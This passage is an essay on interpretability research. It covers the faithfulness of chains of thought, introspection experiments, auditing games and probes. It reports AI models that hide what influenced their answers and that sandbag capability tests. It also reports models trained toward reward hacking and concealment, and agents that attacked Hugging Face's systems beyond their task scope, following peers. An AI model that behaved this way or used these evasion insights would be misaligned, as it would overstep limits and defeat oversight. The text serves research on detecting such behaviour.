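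Interventions address the doubt about random networks fairly well when researchers make a prediction first. A network with random parameters would not answer "Sacramento" when someone replaced its Texas features. The evidence is weaker if researchers first search through many ways of matching an explanation to the activations, because a flexible enough search can find a match even in a random network. Interventions on the original network also address much of the doubt about replacement models, but only for mechanisms that the replacement model has revealed. An intervention may also fail to distinguish between two rival explanations, as Wu and colleagues found when their tests seemed to support an explanation that could not be correct.

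Another reply is that science often has several good descriptions of the same thing. Marr's cash register adds, carries digits and turns cogs, and all three descriptions are true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that definition, two dictionaries can both provide understanding even if they divide the activations differently. This answers much of the doubt about unstable features, but it gives up on finding one true list of the model's concepts.

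It is a weaker answer to Méloux and colleagues, who compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. They acknowledge that such explanations can coexist in physics too. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics start from different quantities, yet predict the same result for every experiment. But two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs someone has tried. In the example of the model that checks for tests, the two explanations disagree about what the model will do with harmful requests that don't look like tests, and only one can be right.

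## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be believed?

A language model can write about itself, so people who want to know why it gave an answer can ask it instead of analysing its activations. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with an easy sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method that schools teach, but the circuit diagram for the answer showed a different one:

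| | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model, rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Inside the model, last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| The model's explanation | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 95 |

The model estimates the sum and works out its last digit in parallel, then combines the two. The estimate of 92 can be off by a few, but the nearest number that ends in 5 is 95.

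The diagram shows no carrying, but this is only weak evidence that the model never carries. There is better evidence that it uses the last-digit route. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume number plus 1959 is the year of publication. When the team replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

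Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's method of addition and its explanation of that method to how it learned each. Training adjusted its weights until it added correctly, while it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing required the explanation to match the method. People also misreport their own reasons, but they at least learned the school method by using it.

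The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and then reads it as part of its input, so the text can help produce the answer. A model can also report on its internal state, for example by saying that it is unsure or that it is thinking about a certain word. For such a report to be accurate, the model would need some access to its own activations.

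### Hints that models don't mention

Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of a chain of thought in 2023. They added something to the prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these additions regularly changed the answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

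In 2025, Anthropic extended this work to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little before they levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for rewards acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

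Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 70% of cases overall, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more open than smaller ones, but the kind of hint made a large difference:

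| What the hint claimed | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

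The remaining hint, which always listed the wrong answer first, changed too few answers to compare. The models' explanations mentioned hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. This is a problem for ordinary users, who often mention their own opinion or an expert's but seldom provide improperly obtained answers.

In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75% of the time, nearly twice the rate Anthropic found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that his judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgement. He also used a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods gave rates of 68% and 99% for Qwen3.5-27B. These percentages depend too much on the judging method to be a fixed measure of a model's honesty,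 but both studies found many cases in which the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

Most people read only the final answer, which leaves out far more than the chain of thought does. In a rougher comparison based on keywords alone, Young found references to the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought but only about 29% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a simpler possibility is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

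### What newer models leave out

Newer models increasingly work as agents, which take in information from emails, files and websites as well as from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the information affects how faithfully a model's stated reasoning reflects its actual reasoning. They studied 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

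The questions had no single correct answer. One was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave the model evidence of the user's political leanings, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a series of emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views. They counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence. They checked whether the model wrote in its reasoning that it had decided to adapt its answer to the user, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the evidence.

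All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views. Tests that put a hint in the user's message may therefore overstate how much an agent's reasoning reveals.

Instructions helped only some of the models. When told to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer, seven models showed a smaller difference in how open their reasoning was about evidence from messages and from tools. In four of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because the reasoning became less open about evidence in the user's message.

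### Complete explanations and useful clues

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still reveal a problem. Suppose a company's AI agent is allowed to approve refunds of up to 500, and it writes that it will split a refund of 800 into two payments to stay under the limit. A supervisor who reads this can stop the payments, even if the text omits other things that influenced the agent. Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable if reading it helps people or another AI system detect bad behaviour. According to Young, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued that a chain of thought can be monitorable without being a complete account of what the model computed.

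One reason to expect useful clues is that a transformer can perform only a limited number of successive steps before it has to write something, since each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. The model can also use its activations for earlier tokens, but this doesn't remove the limit, because a result from layer 40 is available only to later layers, whereas a written token goes back in at the first layer.

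Suppose a model has 60 layers and faces a problem with 500 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes one layer. It can complete at most 60 steps in one pass, so it needs at least nine passes and has to use the text to carry its progress from each pass to the next. Real models may find shortcuts, and their steps don't correspond neatly to layers. But the limit fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that, if it wrote out its working, Sonnet 4.5 could still do school mathematics with part of its activations suppressed.

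Copying a hint takes so few steps that a model told the answer is C can choose C without writing anything down. A low score on hint tests therefore doesn't show that a model could carry out a long and difficult plan without writing parts of it down. However, the limit on layers only forces the model to write down results it needs later. The model can still leave out why it is pursuing a goal, or write in a way that people won't understand.

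Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that part of the text. Young reports that the dependence varied substantially from task to task.

Contradictory answers can reveal unfaithful reasoning even when nobody has planted a hint. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed. If it gives a sensible argument each time, at least one argument probably did not lead to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally do better than other models on such tests, but are still not entirely faithful.

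Gema and colleagues directly measured how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor. They gave another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the conversations from eight of their models and asked it to score how far each answer had been adapted to the user's views. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen adapted answer would score higher than a randomly chosen unadapted one. Guessing would give 50%. With both the reasoning and the answer, the monitor reached 71% to 73%. Including the reasoning added only one or two percentage points when the evidence was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool. An older and weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two or three points in every condition.

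This result is disappointing for monitoring, but adapting an opinion to a reader takes little step-by-step work, so the result doesn't cover the cases in which a model most needs to write its steps down. The eight models all have public weights, so the result may not apply to models with private weights.

### Can a model notice a planted thought?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested a model's reports about its internal state by inserting a known concept into its activations and asking the model what it noticed. Gurnee and colleagues did the same with "lightning".

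He found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word, and then named the right concept. Without the requirement about order, the model could have inferred the injected concept from its own output.

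Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of Anthropic's commercial models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions it normally answers with no, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result.

A model's report of an injected thought is therefore much more informative than a denial. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, the model would detect about 20 injections and raise few or no false alarms. It would miss or misidentify the other 80. If it denied noticing anything in all 80, about 80 of its 180 denials would be wrong.

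In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make it lose track of the question or write nonsense. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, the model often added details that Lindsey warns may be invented, such as that the thought felt unnatural.

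In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model's reports of what it intended draw on its earlier activations. It also shows that such reports can be wrong, because Lindsey had written the word himself.

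### How models detect the injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on models with public weights and traces part of the mechanism. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, some features in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress these "no" features, so the model can answer "yes". This resembles the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found for unfamiliar names, in which the model declines to answer unless other features prevent this. The model seems to use different layers to name the concept.

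The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma's output reported a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared after a training stage that used pairs of better and worse answers.

Training may also make models less likely to report what they detect, because it teaches them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. However, the altered model both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

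These experiments show that some reports depend on the internal state they describe, but not that a model can explain a decision. To notice a foreign concept, a model only has to detect that something is out of place, whereas a correct account of how it added 36 and 59 would have to describe several steps that fit together.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation that gets a model's procedure wrong may still help people predict what the model will do. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answers to most simple sums. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations help in less obvious cases.

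Researchers asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and to explain them. Another language model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. It made one prediction with the explanation and one without. The researchers measured how much the explanations improved the predictions as a share of the largest possible improvement, much as Garg did for the Othello probes.

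If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations helped most with judgements about diabetes and least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%.

Most of these gains came from reasons that another capable model could have supplied, so they don't necessarily mean that the models have special knowledge of themselves. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for the Claude 4.5 models fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the largest fall for any model family was 4.3 percentage points. The falls were small but consistent, and the researchers take them as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making.

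In this study, language models made all the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with both human users and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

Explanations can also make predictions worse. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations in Mayne's study led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who had seen only the first case would have had no reason to doubt the stated principle, and would have used it to predict that the model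 would continue straight again.

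## Does looking inside help people predict or catch bad decisions?

Someone who understands a machine should find a fault in it faster than someone who doesn't. Researchers can therefore test interpretability with an exercise called an auditing game. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another team has to identify the misbehaviour without being told what it is. The researchers check whether looking inside the model helps the second team.

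### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of giving good answers. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

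Four teams are too few to show which methods helped most, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could play it many times. The agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning rather than exact words. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one run in which the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this.

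A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early idea and stop considering others. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may be unrepresentative, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent.

Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. The search does not involve looking inside the model. Marks later wrote that it had proved a good alternative to interpretability in his game, and that this should lower people's estimate of how often interpretability is needed. A developer may find out what a model was taught by searching the training documents, but an auditor who has only the finished model can't do this.

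### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering every user, cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to confess.

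The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion | A helper model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
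| User sampling | A helper model sets up many conversations, and the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations | 22.3% |

The most successful tools used only text. One model, for example, gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, which exposed the favouritism. None of the tools that looked inside the model helped here.

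The team tested five internal tools: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, and a language model trained to describe activations in sentences. How much they helped depended on how the audited model had been trained. Some models had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it. When these models had also received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training not to confess, the tools made the investigator slightly worse.

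The sparse autoencoder did well in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, where it saw features related to AI governance and asked about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two text tools, so the investigator didn't need the autoencoder to find this behaviour.

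A tool can also produce good evidence that the investigator fails to use. For the model that cheated on programming tasks, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering caused a different problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to use such tools better. Their investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even at the time.

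*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a higher score on the same 56 models. Its method trains a model to report the behaviours it has learned. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this method, compared with 53% for the next best and 44% for the best internal tool. However, Sheshadri and colleagues give 58% for their best text tool, which would leave almost no lead. The method also describes only the model's behaviour, not how the model computes it.

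### Models that hide what they can do

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release. A model could seem safer than it is if it deliberately does badly on these tests. Researchers call this sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an auditing game to see whether people could catch sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed as well as they could but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They classified only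 one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called all five honest.

The probes did better than the transcripts in one respect, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered the probes in honest models, and the auditors couldn't tell which detections were correct. After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and other methods that the auditors hadn't used. Some looked promising, but the researchers already knew the answers, and they found no strong evidence that these methods would have let the auditors win.

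Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best, restoring the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now. It solves much of the practical problem without requiring anyone to understand how the model was holding back.

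### Are the test models realistic?

All these games use behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool that helps find them may not help find behaviours that arise naturally. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves traces in the activations that even simple methods can detect, or harder, if the training damages the model in ways that interfere with the tools.

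Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found evidence of such damage in *How to train your model organism*. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study it. They examined models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well an investigator can predict a model's decisions. Each Pando model receives ten facts about a case and answers yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one set, the models decide whether to buy a car. The rule is a short series of yes-or-no questions, like those Singh and colleagues used to describe the neurons of Othello-GPT. The investigator sees ten cases with the model's answers, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and then predicts its answers to other cases.

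Wang and colleagues trained new versions of 80 of these models with the same hidden rules. The originals had learned from examples of the right answer, while the new versions learned from pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage to their other abilities. The originals scored about 86% as high as the unmodified model on ordinary conversation, and the new versions recovered much of the loss. The logit lens tended to become more useful for predicting decisions in the models whose general abilities had improved most. In another collection of 19 models, the logit lens revealed more of the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

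A tool might therefore fail an audit because the test model was damaged. Wang and colleagues also made medical models with biases that a real one might pick up from its training data. One favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another recommends more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third prescribes lower doses for Asian patients. Again, an AI investigator's success at finding these biases depended partly on how well the models had kept their other abilities. This makes it hard to say how often an auditor would catch such a bias in a model that a hospital uses.

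### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders, which the team had worked on extensively, could do a practical task better than existing methods. The task was to detect whether a user's request has a harmful purpose, even when the request is of an unfamiliar kind.

The researchers expected detectors built on autoencoders to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use every activation, so it seemed more likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples than a detector based on a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources. Some of the harmless requests looked harmful, such as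 an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

On the unfamiliar requests, the linear probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.9% of the time. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

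The autoencoders had also lost some of the information. When the team trained a linear probe on activations that an autoencoder had rebuilt, the probe's score hardly changed on familiar requests but fell by about four or five percentage points on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks separated the two groups well because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

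Marks disputed what the negative result shows. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's features might not produce a better detector, so the experiment is a poor test of whether autoencoders find the right features. He also thinks a linear probe used only to sort requests is not really an interpretability method. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one behind the researchers' labels. A probe trained on those labels will learn the researchers' concept, while an autoencoder is supposed to find the model's. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

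These objections weaken the result as evidence about what the autoencoders had found, but someone who just wants to catch harmful requests would still choose the probe. A tool can therefore be very useful without explaining much, since a probe detects information in the model but doesn't show how the model uses it.

### The pragmatic and the ambitious programmes

Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority after their own experiment disappointed and other teams reported similar results when trying to remove knowledge from models or steer them. The few successes seemed narrow or contrived. They still recommend autoencoders for exploring behaviour that nobody can explain.

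*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, by the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers had moved from reverse-engineering networks to working on problems that matter directly for the safety of very powerful AI. They pick a measurable task that stands in for such a problem. They start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and develop new ones only if these fail. They count a method as successful if it helps with the task, even if it doesn't fully explain the model.

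In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by inserting lines that print a few values. Each printout reveals a little, and the programmer may misunderstand what is happening without noticing. Full understanding would be more like a debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run and can expose many mistaken assumptions at once. He thinks this matters most when two explanations predict the same visible behaviour, as when a model may be secretly working against its developers. He also expects future AI to be very different from today's, so he wants to know why a safety method works and when it will stop working.

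Gao would measure progress by testing whether a network still works when researchers replace parts of it according to their explanation of what those parts do. If they have explained a feature correctly, they should be able to replace its real activations with ones predicted from the explanation without hurting the network's performance. If they have found the right circuit, the behaviour should survive demanding changes to everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation. Singh and colleagues did something similar with the neurons of Othello-GPT. Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" under the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers use weaker tests, which they should gradually make stricter. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

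A critic in the comments doubted that the goal is attainable, because an AI system absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time would be easier, but to be certain of even one answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could invalidate it. The critic saw no reason to call the programme ambitious if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than before. Another commenter replied that simple detectors are also limited, because developers who act on a detector's results may encourage models that hide the signal it detects. The commenter said deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the problem.

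In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), the linguist Christopher Potts answers a wider group of sceptics. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed systems. He also lists cases in which analysis improved models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by tracing a network's outputs back to its inputs.

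On safety, however, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. He gives the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or a set of activations responsible. Potts writes that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that it could help make AI safe. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, but he would also invest in interpretability for the time when such tests start to fail.

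Google DeepMind and Gao could easily judge the same result differently. A probe that catches harmful requests is a success for Google DeepMind but explains almost none of what Gao wants to understand. Gao's circuit for matching quotation marks comes much closer to his goal but solves no current safety problem. Potts asks for something harder than either, because he wants to see interpretability help with a problem that arose by accident in a model people were using.

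### Internal evidence before a release

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it audited the model for hidden goals, flattery and other problems. One of the agents that helped held hundreds of conversations with the model at once. Using only these conversations, it found several behaviours that Anthropic describes in the system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model), including the model's tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. The agent with interpretability tools also found notable behaviours when Anthropic used it on real models.

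Looking inside a model can help most when the model may be behaving well because it detects a test. Suppose a model leaks confidential data in 1 of 100 test conversations. Researchers find a direction in its activations that is associated with being tested, suppress it and repeat the conversations. If the model now leaks data in 15 of them, the first result probably made it look safer than it is. If it still leaks data in only 1, they can trust the first result somewhat more. They also have to check that the change did not simply damage the model. For example, they can suppress an unrelated direction of the same size and compare the results.

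In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) treats Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet as an example for his own team to follow. In that work, simple steering of the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Researchers can use steering to learn something about how the model might behave outside a test, even if they can't explain how it recognised the test.

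Anthropic writes that the audit gave it a deeper understanding of Opus 4's aims and tendencies than it had of any earlier model's. It does not say that it based its decision to release the model on internal evidence. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that it is unclear whether present methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding as a risk of relying on interpretability.

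### Explaining the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on an evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Investigators then had to explain a failure that nobody had planted. One group of investigators came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

The agents were supposed to solve a coding benchmark, but VandeHei and Allen report that the agents knew they were targeting an outside company's systems instead. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

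This is a much better record of motives than investigators usually have after an accident. The agent's words show that it had information about the limits of its task, which rules out the simplest excuse, that it misunderstood them. Models also need to write things down to carry out an attack with many steps. But the experiments with hints showed that written reasoning can leave out what changed a decision, and the other agents that took part may have had different reasons.

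The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Their account therefore depends partly on how well one set of language models interpreted the writing of another. People can check a sample of the summaries against the original messages. If 10 of 200 are wrong, they can estimate that about 5% of the rest are wrong too, but they won't know which ones.

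Even a perfect summary would include only the reasons the agents wrote down. To test whether the example of its peers influenced an agent, researchers could restart it from the same point many times, with and without the messages about what the others were doing. If the agent continued the attack in 80 of 100 runs with the messages and 20 of 100 without them, its stated reason would have strong support. If it continued equally often either way, that reason would probably be wrong or incomplete, and researchers would have to look for another in its instructions, training or activations.

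## Must a system be understood before it is trusted with serious decisions?

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face needed an explanation because something had already gone wrong. It is less clear whether anyone needs an explanation before relying on a system that seems to work. Philosophers have debated this mostly through examples from medicine, where doctors often use treatments they can't explain.

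### Treatments that nobody can explain

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century because patients who take it do better, though nobody is sure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge AI in the same way. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, a reply to him, London thinks that unexplained decisions are common in medicine and that evidence of a system's accuracy matters most.

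Good explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. A patient who asked for reasons would have received a clear and plausible explanation for an operation more drastic than she needed.

London argues that a hospital should approve a diagnostic network for one specified task, test it on varied groups of patients, compare it with normal care in a trial and keep checking it afterwards. If the network does better than a more readable system, insisting on the readable one leads to worse diagnoses. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans show an early cancer, and that the network finds 95 of them and the readable system 90. The hospital would miss five more cancers by using the readable system.

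Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that even a reliable system damages care if doctors can't explain its decisions to patients. He would allow such systems only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose advice the doctor can confirm independently, as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestions.

Lithium is also a weaker precedent than it seems. A psychiatrist can't explain how the drug works, but she can tell a patient which symptoms led her to prescribe it. If an opaque network made the diagnosis, she could cite good trial results but couldn't tell the patient which facts about him led to it. This matters most when patients compete for something scarce, because a patient who loses an intensive care bed to someone else has good reason to ask why. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explanations when hospitals use AI to allocate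 resources.

### Is it a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they assume human decisions are easier to understand. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence but cannot explain how her brain weighed them. A loan officer may prefer a well-dressed applicant without realising it.

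In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers did not mention its position, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku when it described carrying the 1, they gave an explanation that sounded reasonable but did not describe what had happened.

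Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from AI because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, according to Emma Young's (2022) report for the British Psychological Society.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to oppose it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
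2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, that concern is mistaken.

The evidence about human self-knowledge supports the first premise, but the second does not follow from it. If judges and machines are equally opaque, people might reasonably want more transparency from both. They may also be able to check a human decision without seeing inside a brain. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that a patient can question a human decision-maker about the decision. She can ask whether her doctor considered a new medicine she is taking, and if he didn't, he can reconsider. A language model can also answer such questions, but its answers may not describe how it reached the decision.

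Zerilli and colleagues still want machines to explain their decisions, but in the way people explain theirs to one another, by giving reasons and leaving out the inner workings. A car insurer's system might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. She can use this information without knowing anything about the network. But when a machine fails because of a technical fault, engineers need to know what is wrong inside it, and an explanation for customers won't help them.

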